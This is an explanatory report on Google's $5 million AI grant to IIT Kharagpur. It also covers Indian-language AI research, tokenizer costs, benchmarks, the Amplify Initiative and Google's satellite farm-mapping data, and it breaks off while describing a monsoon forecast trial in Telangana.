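# Google's $5 million for AI research at IIT Kharagpur

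## What did Google promise IIT Kharagpur?

On 21 November 2026, Google announced it would give $5 million to the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, a public engineering university in eastern India. The money is for applied research in artificial intelligence (AI), AI education and AI tools on the institute's campus. Google named Indian languages, materials science, agriculture and educational technology as the research fields. The institute celebrated its 75th anniversary the same day.

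IIT Kharagpur is the oldest of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a group of universities that India's central government funds. It opened in 1951, four years after independence, in the West Bengal town of Kharagpur. Its site had been a detention camp for people fighting British rule. Prime Minister Narendra Modi recalled this history at the anniversary, according to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi Unveils Commemorative Coin At IIT Kharagpur's 75th Anniversary* (2026). Suman Chakraborty is the institute's director.

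Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, graduated from IIT Kharagpur, where he met his wife, Anjali, who is also a graduate. The institute has given him an honorary doctorate and her a distinguished alumnus award, as The Statesman noted in *Google’s CEO Sundar Pichai visits Bharat GI Coffee Lounge*. Before the $5 million grant, Google and the institute already had a joint project, the Amplify Initiative, which Google described in *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* as an effort to build datasets in several Indian languages. Pichai has visited the institute's Amplify stall at an expo, as NE Herald reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai at IIT Kharagpur expo stall*. His tie to the institute influences most of what both sides have said about the money.

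Some reports call the money an investment. None of them says that Google receives a stake in anything, so "grant" is the better word.

### From a meeting to a blog post

Chakraborty met Pichai at Google's headquarters in December 2025, accompanied by four alumni of the institute: Asoke Deysarkar, Arjun Malhotra, Roy Da Silva and Sailendra Kumar. ThePrint's *IIT-Kharagpur director meets Google CEO* (2025) relays a statement describing the talks, which were about new initiatives in education and research, as "strategic, forward-looking, and impact-driven". Pichai agreed in principle to explore a visit to Kharagpur. Careers360's *IIT Kharagpur director meets Google CEO* repeats the statement almost word for word, so the two articles are effectively one source. The grant may well have come out of this meeting, since the subjects match and Chakraborty later gave Pichai much of the credit for the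 money. But this is a guess, because the remarks by Google that newspapers quoted in November do not mention the meeting.

In September 2026 Pichai sent the institute a video message for its anniversary. Newspapers mostly reported his memories: Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai recalls IIT Kharagpur memories as institute celebrates 75 years* (2026) lists campus life, friendships, academic work and meeting Anjali. According to Business Today, he also recalled learning to program at Kharagpur and carrying floppy disks around the campus, and he called his education there "truly a gift". He expects AI to move out of the laboratory over the next five years and be used by "people doing the work", including farmers, healthcare workers, government officials and developers. The grant reflects similar thinking, as it funds the use of AI in particular trades and subjects.

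The main celebration took place on Saturday 21 November. Modi attended and unveiled a commemorative coin (India Education Diary, *Prime Minister Shri Narendra Modi participates in Platinum Jubilee celebrations*, 2026). According to Maiti's *PM Modi says breaking barriers in thinking has unlocked India's potential* (2026), his speech focused on what India had achieved over the past 12 years by breaking barriers in thinking.

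Google released its news the same day. Pichai announced the grant in a blog post, according to Free Press Journal's *This Will Help Implement PM Modi’s Vision*. That article doesn't say he was at the ceremony, and neither do two other detailed accounts, Prokerala's *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur* (2026) and The Pioneer's *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026).

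### The three parts of the grant

In a blog post quoted in Rediff's *Google's $5 Million Boost For IIT Kharagpur's AI Future* (2026), Google said the money was meant to "help develop and accelerate advanced AI research" and to train India's next generation of scientific and technical talent. Google divided the grant into applied research, education and what it calls capacity building.

Under applied research, the institute's researchers and students will work on practical problems in four fields:

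- Indic languages, Google's term for the languages of India, among them Hindi, Bengali and Tamil.
- Materials science, the study of how the make-up and structure of a substance give it its properties, and of how to design better ones.
- Agriculture.
- Educational technology, meaning software and other tools for teaching and learning.

Google described this research as both "advanced" and "applied". "Advanced AI research" could mean inventing new kinds of models, but the four fields and the stress on real-world problems suggest making AI methods work for a particular crop, language or classroom. Such a project can still produce new methods, though people would judge it first by whether it solved the problem.

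Many accounts of the grant leave out materials science, probably because Pichai did not mention it when he praised the institute's existing work in Indic languages, agriculture and education. Prokerala opened its article with those three fields. Google's list of the four fields the grant will fund also includes materials science. That is the only field for which Google has not pointed to work at Kharagpur that the money would speed up, though the institute may have plenty.

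The education part of the grant will expand AI training and course development. Every detailed account says students and faculty will benefit, but the outlets differ on a third group. Free Press Journal lists school teachers, The Pioneer "teachers" and Prokerala "educators". A programme for school teachers would extend the grant to classrooms that the institute does not run, whereas "educators" could mean lecturers at other colleges. The education part is also separate from the research on educational technology. A course that teaches lecturers how to use AI would come under education, while building a tutoring program and testing it on pupils would come under research.

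Capacity building is the vaguest of the three. Free Press Journal describes it as money for the university's AI frameworks and tooling, meant to improve technology across the campus. A framework, in AI, is usually a library of ready-made code that programmers use to build and train models. Tooling is the software around it, for jobs such as preparing data, tracking experiments and running a finished model. Both words suggest software, but The Pioneer writes of "infrastructure" and "technological resources", which could include computers and specialised chips. A large purchase of such hardware could use up much of a $5 million budget.

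### What Pichai, Google and Chakraborty said

Pichai said he hoped the partnership would shape the next generation of students "just as IIT Kharagpur shaped my own", Free Press Journal reports. He also said that programmes like this one would help carry out Modi's vision of AI that benefits everyone in India.

The company's statement is more general. "Building AI that works for everyone requires deep collaboration and strong academic leadership," Google said, according to Prokerala, and it added that the research would benefit communities in India and elsewhere. In published newspaper accounts, Google attaches no targets to these hopes, such as a number of languages, farmers or trained teachers, against which anyone could later check the result.

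Chakraborty spoke mainly about Pichai. Rediff, whose article comes from the Press Trust of India news agency, quotes him as saying that Pichai had "envisaged" the support. In Free Press Journal's version of his remarks to the same agency, Chakraborty said that Pichai played a key role in facilitating the money and that the institute was proud of him. A Malayalam-language report by Nath (2026) for the news site Metro Vaartha describes the role as decisive. "Envisaged" implies that the support was Pichai's idea, while "facilitating" may mean only that he helped it through. All three versions come from Chakraborty, who had good reason to thank Pichai generously because he directs the institute that gets the money. They do suggest that the grant began with Pichai's interest in his old university. The detailed reports mention no competition in which other universities could have applied.

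### Why the rupee figures differ

Google stated the grant in dollars, and Indian journalists converted it into rupees at different exchange rates. Rediff, Free Press Journal and The Pioneer give about 46 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), Nath gives about 45 crore, and an article on the business news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) gives about 42 crore. For a $5 million grant, these totals imply rates of about 92, 90 and 84 rupees to the dollar.

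The grant is worth 46.5 crore rupees at the Indian central bank's reference rate for Friday 20 November, the last working day before the Saturday announcement. MSEI's *Historical Data for RBI Reference Rate* (2026), a stock exchange's archive of the Reserve Bank of India's rates, lists 92.97 rupees to the dollar for that day. On the two days before, the rate was about 93.35, which would make the grant worth 46.7 crore. Business Standard's *Rupee set for best monthly gain in 8 years* (2026) put Friday's market rate at 92.68 rupees to the dollar, close to the reference rate.

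| Source of the figure | Rupees to the dollar | Value of $5 million, in crore |
|---|---|---|
| Moneycontrol Hindi | 84 (implied) | 42 |
| Nath | 90 (implied) | 45 |
| Rediff, Free Press Journal, The Pioneer | 92 (implied) | 46 |
| Business Standard, market rate on 20 November | 92.68 | 46.3 |
| MSEI, official rate on 20 November | 92.97 | 46.5 |

So 46 crore is right, allowing for rounding. A rate from a few weeks earlier cannot explain the lower totals, because the rupee had been rising that month and an older rate would have given a higher total. On 15 October, for example, MSEI listed the dollar at 95.07 rupees, which would have made the grant worth 47.5 crore. The 45 crore figure could be a round number. The 42 crore figure is based on a rate that was too low even a year earlier, when the dollar was at around 88.70 rupees, according to a dealer quoted by Pratiksha (2025) in *India Rupee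 Review*.

Nobody can yet say how many rupees the institute will receive. If Google pays in dollars, the amount will depend on the exchange rate on the day of each payment. Between mid-October and late November 2026, the value of $5 million changed by more than one crore rupees.

### What Google has not disclosed

The detailed accounts, including Free Press Journal's, updated on 23 November, omit several terms, such as the dates of those payments and how long the grant will last. Receiving $5 million in a single year would allow a quick start and some large purchases. Spread over five years, it would come to $1 million a year, which would better suit long projects and doctoral students.

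The accounts also don't show how Google and the institute will divide the money among research, education and capacity building, or among the four research fields. The announcement would still be accurate if most of the grant went to language research and materials science got a single small project.

It is also unclear what form the $5 million will take. Google calls it "funding", which most readers will take to mean cash, but Google sells cloud computing, and technology companies often support universities partly with credits for their own services. Credits can be valuable to a laboratory that trains models, but they cannot pay a student's stipend or a field worker who records speech in a village.

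The published accounts name no projects or lead researchers, and they do not say who will choose the projects. Google's influence over the research would depend on whether the institute chooses alone, Google approves each project, or a joint committee decides.

Google has not said who will own the datasets, software and patents from the research, or whether the institute must release them to the public. In the remarks that newspapers carried, it also did not say whether the company itself or Google.org, its philanthropic arm, will pay. Google's earlier *Powering India's AI Progress*, which announced money for four government-backed AI centres, named Google.org as the source and gave the purpose of individual centres' work. The source of the money is connected to ownership because a philanthropic gift usually leaves the results with the university, while a company that pays for research from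 its own budget may ask for a licence to use them or an early look at them.

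## Why do Indian languages need AI research, and what has Kharagpur done?

India has 22 official languages, and about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*. The leading models can hold a conversation in Hindi or Tamil, but they still do better in English, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges. This gap starts with the text the models are trained on.

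### Too little text

A large language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, checking the prediction and adjusting itself, many billions of times. The less text it has in a language, the less it can learn of the grammar, the vocabulary and what people have written in that language. FineWeb, a widely used open collection of web pages, has more than 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2, has 11.17 billion Hindi words, roughly one for every 1,250 in English. The word counts come from *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by the chipmaker NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras.

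Hindi has a lot of text available for AI training by Indian standards. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists how much text the FineWeb2 dataset holds for smaller languages. Marathi has 1.5 billion words for 99 million speakers, or about 16 words per speaker, while Maithili has about one. Santali has 800,000 words for 7.7 million speakers, and Dogri has 600,000 words. The list gives no word count for Rajasthani, which has nearly 26 million speakers.

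Model makers have sometimes used even less Indian-language text than the web offers. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), a paper from an Indian model-building project, reports that Indian languages made up 0.01% of the training data for Meta's LLaMA, though that figure is for an older model.

Models carry over much of what they learn in English to other languages, so scarce data does less damage than it would if they learned each language separately. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models trained mostly on English have handled some poorly served languages better than models built for those languages, probably because they draw on concepts that many languages share. But it also notes that traces of English word choice and grammar turn up in the other languages.

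### Why a Hindi sentence costs more than an English one

Computers store text as bytes, and most web pages use an encoding called UTF-8. It uses one byte for each unaccented English letter and three for each character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. So "hello" takes 5 bytes, while the Hindi greeting "नमस्ते" (namaste) takes 18. Computers store the greeting as six characters: the consonants na, ma, sa and ta, a sign that removes the vowel from sa, and a sign that gives ta the vowel e.

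A program called a tokenizer then groups the bytes into tokens. Its makers usually start from single bytes, find the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merge that pair into a new token, and repeat until they have a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, most of the merges produce pieces of English text. A common word like "hello" typically ends up as a single token, whereas a tokenizer with no merges for Devanagari would split "नमस्ते" into 18 tokens.

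Real tokenizers fall in between. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) tested nine public tokenizers on 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages, and divided each language's token count by the count for the same sentences in English. The table gives some of these ratios and the estimated monthly cost of a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Language | GPT-4 tokenizer | GPT-4o tokenizer | Sarvam 105B tokenizer | Monthly cost on GPT-4o, in rupees |
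|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 56,640 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 89,145 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 | 97,300 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 102,829 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 112,000 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 283,601 |

Companies that sell access to models charge per token, so the cost rises in proportion to the ratio. Arimbur and colleagues assumed 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English, and used list prices from 5 November 2026. They multiplied the English cost by each language's ratio. The same calculation for Santali, which needs 13.72 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, gives about 777,000 rupees. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so it can handle only a fifth as much Odia as English, and a longer string of tokens takes longer to produce.

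OpenAI's later tokenizer, which its software library also links to GPT-5, removed most of the extra tokens needed for Hindi and Marathi. Santali needs slightly more tokens with it than with the old one. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, has kept the ratio at 2.5 or below for every language in the study, so a high ratio results from a choice about what to put in the vocabulary.

The model's price can matter more to a buyer than the language. By the same estimate, the chatbot would cost 47,300 rupees in Odia on the smaller GPT-5 mini and 5,100 rupees on Sarvam 105B, both less than it would cost in English on GPT-4o. Arimbur and colleagues work for Havon AI, which has built a competing tokenizer, but they left that tokenizer out of this comparison and released their raw counts.

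They also left out Google's Gemini, since Google does not publish its tokenizer. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025), a paper on correcting grammatical errors, gives some figures for it. Gemini's tokenizer needed the fewest tokens of those compared, at 1.76 per word of Bengali, and Meta's Llama 4 used 2.3 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.5 Flash on Tamil. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used the tokenizer of Gemma 4, Google's openly available model, to count the tokens in a huge set of translated documents. The translations took 1.26 times as many tokens as the English in Hindi, 2.93 times as many in Odia and 4.92 times as many in Santali. Many of those documents contain code and formulas that the translators left unchanged, so the ratios for ordinary prose are probably higher.

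Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters and mix in English, which happens to avoid part of the problem. This "Hinglish" needs only 1.28 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer. Mizo is also written in Latin letters but still needs about 1.8 times as many, so the alphabet explains only part of the difference.

A tokenizer that makes text cheaper to process does not necessarily split words in better places. Arimbur and colleagues checked how often tokenizers cut Hindi and Marathi words at the joins between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending. No tokenizer made more than 35% of its cuts there. Cutting at those joins might help a model learn how words work, and a university group can study the problem without a giant budget.

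### What translation can supply

One remedy for a language with too little text is to translate English text by machine. In October 2026 NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released what they believe is the largest open collection for Indian languages. It has 2.83 trillion tokens and covers all 22 official languages in their own scripts, and twelve of them also in Latin letters.

Google's Gemma 4 translated whole English documents into the twelve larger languages. The same model then scored each translation out of 100 against the original. The team kept translations that scored at least 75, sent the rest back to the model with a list of the errors, and threw out any that failed again. Of the Hindi text they kept, 93% had passed on the first attempt, compared with 57% of the Kannada.

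The team acknowledges that a model may score its own work too highly. Human checking was limited, with an initial review of 92 Hindi documents, and later reviews found leftover English words and inconsistent technical terms. The team has yet to show that the automatic scores match native speakers' judgement for the ten smaller languages, which were mostly translated by a different model. The collection has 40.8 billion tokens of Santali, and their quality is hard to judge.

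To test whether the data helps, the researchers continued training a partly trained NVIDIA model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. One version used only Indian-language data that was already public, while another combined public web text with the new translations. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over languages.

| Test | Before further training | Public data only | With the new translations |
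|---|---|---|---|
| MILU (questions from Indian exams) | 44.4 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge, translated) | 29.3 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, translated) | 53.7 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, translated) | 40.4 | 67.7 | 75.7 |

Most of the improvement came from simply including Indian languages in the training. The new translations added eight points in mathematics but only 1.3 on the Indian exams. That is roughly as expected, since arithmetic is the same in every language, while English web pages cover Indian history less well. The team trained each version only once, so a difference as small as 1.3 points could be chance.

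More translation also brought diminishing returns. In a separate trial with Punjabi, a pool of 10 billion translated tokens raised the mathematics score from 66.7 to 78.2, and a pool three times as large added only another 1.6 points. Script made a much bigger difference. On Malayalam mathematics questions typed in Latin letters, a model trained on translations in Malayalam script scored 30.1, while one trained on Latin-letter versions scored 73.1. The training methods differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to matter if people type to these systems on ordinary phone keyboards.

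Training on Indian languages did not ruin the model's English. In a further trial, scores fell slightly on half of the twelve English measures and rose by 12 to 14 points on one coding test.

Translating English text can't give a model knowledge that nobody wrote down in English. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question about which folk song people in Chhattisgarh sing to Lord Shiva and the goddess Durga. The answer is Goura geet. A model could learn this from an English page if someone wrote one, but most local knowledge of this kind, about crops, remedies, courts or festivals, is much more likely to be written in the local language or not written down at all.

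### Tests that can mislead

Researchers need good tests to tell whether any of this is working, and many of the tests are translations too. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, for instance, reports Claude models' scores in other languages as a percentage of their English score on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions. Such a test shows whether a model can do the same task in Hindi as in English, but it reveals much less about whether the model knows anything about India. Storyboard18's *OpenAI develops IndQA to improve AI reasoning across India’s languages* reports OpenAI's further complaint that the top models now all score too highly on MMMLU, another translated test, for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI asked 261 experts to help write its replacement, IndQA, which has 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life.

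Tests written in India can also be flawed. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat reviewed MILU, whose roughly 79,000 questions come from Indian examinations, and removed 3,567 entries that they could not repair. Some referred to a missing chart, and others asked the candidate to choose between missing numbered statements. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the corrected version, more than the 1.3 points that the new translations had added on the old one. The researchers have not yet rerun the training comparison on the corrected test.

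They found stranger faults in *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests in 14 languages whether a model follows instructions, such as using a certain letter a set number of times. The program that marks the answers came from an English test. One of its checks silently replaced letters from Indian scripts with random Latin ones. In 2,171 cases the program didn't enforce the instruction at all but still produced a normal-looking score.

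Karya, an Indian organisation that is helping Anthropic build tests on farming and law, argues that tests from elsewhere can hide AI systems' failures in the languages and conditions where people use them. In August 2026, AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched a platform for testing AI on Indian languages, accents and dialects (Rediff, *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts*, 2026). In *BhashaSutra*, Kumar, Raj and Saha (2026) surveyed more than 200 datasets and 50 benchmarks for Indian languages and found that most of the work goes to a few larger languages, so the shortage seems to be worse for the others.

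### How well do current models do?

The most thorough evidence for the smaller languages is IndicParam, a test that Maheshwari and colleagues published in December 2025. Its 13,207 multiple-choice questions come from India's national qualifying exam for university teachers. They cover eleven languages, from Marathi and Gujarati to Bodo and Santali, plus a mixture of Sanskrit and English. Most of the questions test knowledge, and a minority test grammar.

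Of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 58%. GPT-5 scored 45%, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.1% and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 42.7%. Each question has four options, so guessing would earn about 25%, and several small models scored barely above that. No model got more than 53% in Bodo or Santali. Gemini scored 72.4% in Sanskrit, even though there is little Sanskrit text on the web.

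The test has no English version, so a low score may reflect the exam's difficulty as much as a weak grasp of the language. The researchers also limited the open models' answers to 50 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. None of the models is more recent than 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The gap between English and Hindi has since closed on at least one kind of task. In August 2026, Jain and colleagues published 3,471 short factual questions about India in English and 19 Indian languages. Gemma 4 answered 62.2% correctly in English, 66.9% in Hindi, 60.7% in Marathi and 58.1% in Gujarati. It also beat Sarvam 30B, a model built for Indian languages, which scored 48.7% in English and about 39% in Hindi, an estimate based on its results in each subject.

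Their figures for some other languages look unreliable. Gemma's Telugu score is 0.1 or 0.2 points above its Odia score in each of nine subjects. Commercial studies has only 153 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 0.65 points, and simply counting answers cannot produce a gap of 0.2. The results for English, Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati don't have this problem.

Gemma often lacked knowledge of India, whatever the language of the question. Even in English, it answered only 38.1% of the questions on Indian sport and 50.8% of those on Indian law correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.9% overall in English, but the researchers had used the same model to write the questions, which probably helped it.

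On tasks with more steps, models still do worse in Indian languages than in English. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tests whether a model can turn an ordinary question into a working database query, which an official might use to look up crop prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 50.8% of tasks in English and on an average of 44.3% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The gap was 6.1 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, 7.0 for Sarvam 105B, from an Indian specialist, and 18.6 for Google's older Gemma 3 27B.

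### The Amplify Initiative

Before the grant, Google and IIT Kharagpur were already working on gaps in AI models' local knowledge through the Amplify Initiative. The project asks people with professional experience to write down information that models lack or get wrong, instead of gathering whatever is on the web. Mainack Mondal, an assistant professor of computer science, and Partha Pratim Chakrabarti, a former director of the institute, lead Kharagpur's part of the project, and the doctoral student Gunjan Balde is a main contributor.

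Google Research developed the method with Makerere University in Uganda, in a pilot across Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. It begins with local partners, usually universities or charities, who know which experts to approach and what would make the work worth their time. Together they choose fields in which a bad answer could do harm, such as health, education or finance, and divide them into topics. Health, for example, includes maternal health, vaccination and tropical diseases. They use the topics to decide whom to recruit, such as midwives as well as doctors for maternal health.

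The recruits then take a course, in workshops and on an Android app, on how generative AI works, how it can cause harm and how to label data without adding their own bias. The app lets them write only after this training. In the pilot they wrote "adversarial" queries, questions likely to draw an unsafe or misleading answer from a model. They labelled each query with its topic, the type of problem (misinformation, for instance) and any social group it concerned. The app gave automatic feedback and flagged queries too similar to ones already in the collection.

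Researchers who knew the language and the country then translated the queries and judged whether they were relevant, coherent and fluent, with some help from AI, according to *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, 2025) on Google's research blog. Contributors could receive payment, a certificate and authorship credit for the data. Such credit is unusual, since most people who label data for AI companies are anonymous.

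The pilot trained 259 experts, of whom 155 contributed 8,091 queries in seven languages, or about 52 per contributor. Google's later announcement for India refers to seven African languages, but Rashid counts English among the seven. Health accounted for 2,076 queries and education for 1,469. The dataset is open to anyone. Rashid and colleagues present it mainly as a way to test models, and they do not show in the pilot that training on it makes a model safer.

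Google announced in July 2025 that its Indian partner would begin building free datasets in several languages, on subjects including healthcare and safety. The institute has since described two strands of work. One collects teaching advice suited to a region's language, culture and exam formats, which would be useful to anyone building an AI tutor. The other collects judgements about how safe particular places are at particular times. Rashid also described a possible new approach in which experts would question Gemini in their own language and correct its answers, producing material for improving a model as well as for finding its mistakes.

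The announcement and the institute's description of the project contain no results from India. They don't give the number of experts, queries or languages, or point to a finished dataset. An Indian dataset may exist, but for now the African pilot is the only evidence of what the method can produce.

### Kharagpur's own research on language and culture

Kharagpur's language work predates Google's funding. Kumar and colleagues list two collections of emotional speech, from 2009 and 2011, that carry the institute's initials. A more recent example is Somnath Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, defended in December 2025. Banerjee worked with the Kharagpur computer scientist Animesh Mukherjee. Part of the thesis deals with models that give culturally offensive answers, or that behave safely in English but less safely in other languages.

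Banerjee's team built a set of test questions covering twelve main cultures and used it to look for harmful answers. They then trained a model on pairs of better and worse replies so that it would learn to prefer the better ones. They also developed a method called Soteria to address uneven safety across languages. A language model contains many small components called attention heads, which help it work out which earlier words matter for the next one. Soteria identifies the heads that matter most for a given language and adjusts those, leaving most of the model unchanged. Banerjee reports that it substantially reduced unsafe answers, both in languages with plenty of text and in languages with little.

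This approach suits a university because it starts from a model that somebody else has paid to train and doesn't need a vast amount of new text in each language. It can make a model's answers in Bengali more careful, but it cannot add Bengali facts that the model never learned.

### A few experts or a hundred thousand speakers

Google has backed Project Vaani at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, which records ordinary people talking. By July 2025 the project had released nearly 21,500 hours of speech in 86 languages, from more than 112,000 speakers in 120 districts. That averages about eleven and a half minutes per speaker.

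Recordings on this scale can train a system to handle accents, dialects and background noise, with a variety that no group of 155 experts could supply. They also cover languages that people speak far more than they write. But only 835 hours, about 4%, had transcripts, and speech-to-text systems learn most directly from transcribed recordings. No one checks whether what the speakers say is correct, either. A farmer's description of a treatment for a sick cow is good evidence of how people in that district talk, but it is not reliable veterinary advice.

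A company can use a small expert collection, even a few hundred well-chosen questions, to find where its model fails. A nurse, for example, can spot a dangerous answer about pregnancy that would look fine to a software engineer. But the collection is too small to teach a model a major language. Even at 50 words each, 8,091 queries would total about 400,000 words, compared with the 1.5 billion words of Marathi already in FineWeb2.

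Those 400,000 words would be a much larger addition for the smallest languages, equal to half of all the Santali in FineWeb2 and two-thirds of the Dogri. Santali also has the worst token ratio on GPT-4o's tokenizer and is one of the two lowest-scoring languages in IndicParam. Many of its speakers live in West Bengal, where Kharagpur is. Google is separately funding an Indic language hub at IIT Bombay, so Kharagpur has less reason to spend its share on Hindi, where the large companies have already made most of the progress.

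## What could the research do for farmers and for materials science?

Google and IIT Kharagpur named no farming or materials project when they announced the grant. Pichai praised the agricultural work but gave no example of it in the remarks Prokerala published.

In January 2026 IIT Kharagpur held a two-day workshop on AI for materials, weather and the life sciences, and listed agricultural innovation among the national priorities behind it. Sudeshna Sarkar, one of the organisers, chaired the session on weather and climate, where a speaker from the India Meteorological Department's Kolkata office discussed how the department could use AI in its services. No talk had crops in its title. Two good places to start on work for farmers are weather forecasting, whose effects on Indian farmers researchers have tested, and Google's maps of Indian farms, which developers can use for free.

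### How Google maps a farm

Google offers two linked datasets. Agricultural Landscape Understanding (ALU) maps field boundaries, and Agricultural Monitoring and Event Detection (AMED) estimates what is growing in each field and when the farmer sowed and harvested it.

*Smallholder Agricultural Landscape Understanding* (Dua, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents ALU as the first national system to map fields, trees and water bodies together. A model marks these features on high-resolution satellite images. It may outline the same field differently on different days, or miss it, so the software picks one version, balancing its quality against how recent it is. The software also joins fields split between two images and trims sharp spikes off the outlines (Dua et al., 2025). Google typically updates the outlines every 6 to 12 months and the crop data every 15 days, according to its *Understanding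 the data*.

For the crops, AMED uses two kinds of public satellite, Sentinel-1, which carries radar, and Sentinel-2, which records visible and infrared light. Its first step is to find the growing season. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so the software calculates a greenness index:

(near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 10% of red light scores 0.6, while bare soil reflecting 30% and 20% scores 0.2. *Farm-Level, In-Season Crop Identification for India* (Deshpande, Reehal and colleagues, 2025) discards cloudy readings, smooths the rest over 20 days and counts a field as green at 0.4 or above. The start and end of each green stretch are the estimated sowing and harvest dates. The software merges stretches less than a month apart because clouds can make one crop look like two, but it can also merge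 two real crops if the farmer replants quickly.

A second model then identifies the crop. Google's researchers first trained it on unlabelled satellite records from across India, teaching it to fill in large parts of each record that they had hidden. They then fine-tuned it on fields where surveyors had recorded the crop in person. The surveyors collected about 70,000 labels in seven states, but only 32,208 passed the checks. Many of the others lay outside any mapped field or did not match a plausible season. The model uses a year of satellite readings to classify the crop as one of twelve, which cover nearly 90% of India's cultivated area, or to place it in a category for everything else.

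### How accurate are the maps?

Deshpande and colleagues report 94% agreement with official statistics in winter and 75% in the monsoon season. These figures measure how closely the model's mix of crops matches the official mix, not the share of fields it gets right. They ignore the total area, so a map that found exactly half the area of every crop would score 100%.

The system's monsoon score is 97% in West Bengal, Kharagpur's own state, even though it found only 1.75 million hectares of crops there, almost two-thirds less than the official figure of 4.96 million. The researchers attribute such gaps to errors in the field outlines or in the official statistics.

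Their field-by-field tests are more useful for learning about a particular farm. In the table, precision is the percentage of the model's labels for a crop that are correct, and recall is the percentage of fields growing that crop that the model identifies. All figures are for 90 days after the estimated start of the season.

| Crop and season | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, monsoon | 89 | 81 |
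| Cotton, monsoon | 68 | 82 |
| Maize, monsoon | 50 | 22 |
| Wheat, winter | 79 | 85 |
| Mustard, winter | 74 | 72 |
| Sorghum, winter | 56 | 68 |

The rice figures could support planning for a district. A bank deciding on one farmer's loan should be more careful, since about one in nine fields labelled as rice grows something else. The model also identified barely a fifth of the monsoon maize, although maize was among its top two guesses for half of it. The researchers tested the model only on fields that had passed their checks on outline and season, so its accuracy across all fields is probably lower.

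The outlines also contain errors. In a pilot in 19 villages in the southern state of Telangana, Dua and colleagues measured 82% accuracy at the level of individual fields. The system wrongly split fields in 7.45% of cases and misplaced boundaries in 8.18%.

Small plots are hard for AMED because it works with a grid of points 10 metres apart and ignores those less than 10 metres from the edge of a field, where a neighbour's crop could affect the reading. A square field of 0.2 hectares is about 45 metres across, which leaves an inner square of 25 metres with room for about six points. A strip of the same area, 20 metres wide and 100 metres long, leaves room for almost none. In Telangana, 79.3% of winter rice fields are smaller than 0.2 hectares, according to *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025).

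Coarser images make field outlines less certain. In *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026), one mapped shape may be a whole field, part of a field or several small fields combined. ALU's sharper images help with this but not with mixed planting, because AMED takes the median reading across each field, which blends two crops growing side by side into one signal.

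### What could Kharagpur add?

West Bengal would suit this work because the maps miss so much farmland there and the fields are close to the Kharagpur campus. A team could survey a sample of villages to check whether absent outlines, monsoon cloud or the official figures explain the missing land. Surveyors could also record actual sowing and harvest dates, which Google's researchers had to estimate.

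Local crop knowledge would help too. Google's twelve crops leave out potatoes and jute, which both matter in West Bengal. Deshpande and colleagues also kept locations and calendar dates out of the model so that it would work in new places, and they suggest adding regional knowledge afterwards. Their system labelled 17.6 million fields as monsoon wheat, although wheat is a winter crop in India. Some of those fields were probably winter wheat with an early estimated sowing date, and a local crop calendar could help separate them from plain mistakes.

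Businesses and state governments are already building on the maps. Talekar (2026), in *Scaling Agri Resilience*, describes a company that uses them to help farmers get credit, and a Telangana pilot that sends advice on crop stress and pests. Talekar, who leads this research at Google DeepMind, reports how many farmers and hectares such services could reach, but no measured change in harvests or incomes. Kharagpur could measure those changes. It could also combine the maps with its language work to give farmers advice in Bengali or Santali that an agronomist has checked.

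### Does better information change what farmers do?

Fiona Burlig and four other economists tested this in Telangana in 2022 with a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers there must decide how much land to plant before they know when the rain will come, and some expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, the researchers randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. The forecast went to 497 households in 100 villages, 248 households in 50 villages received insurance, and 495 households in 100 villages received neither.

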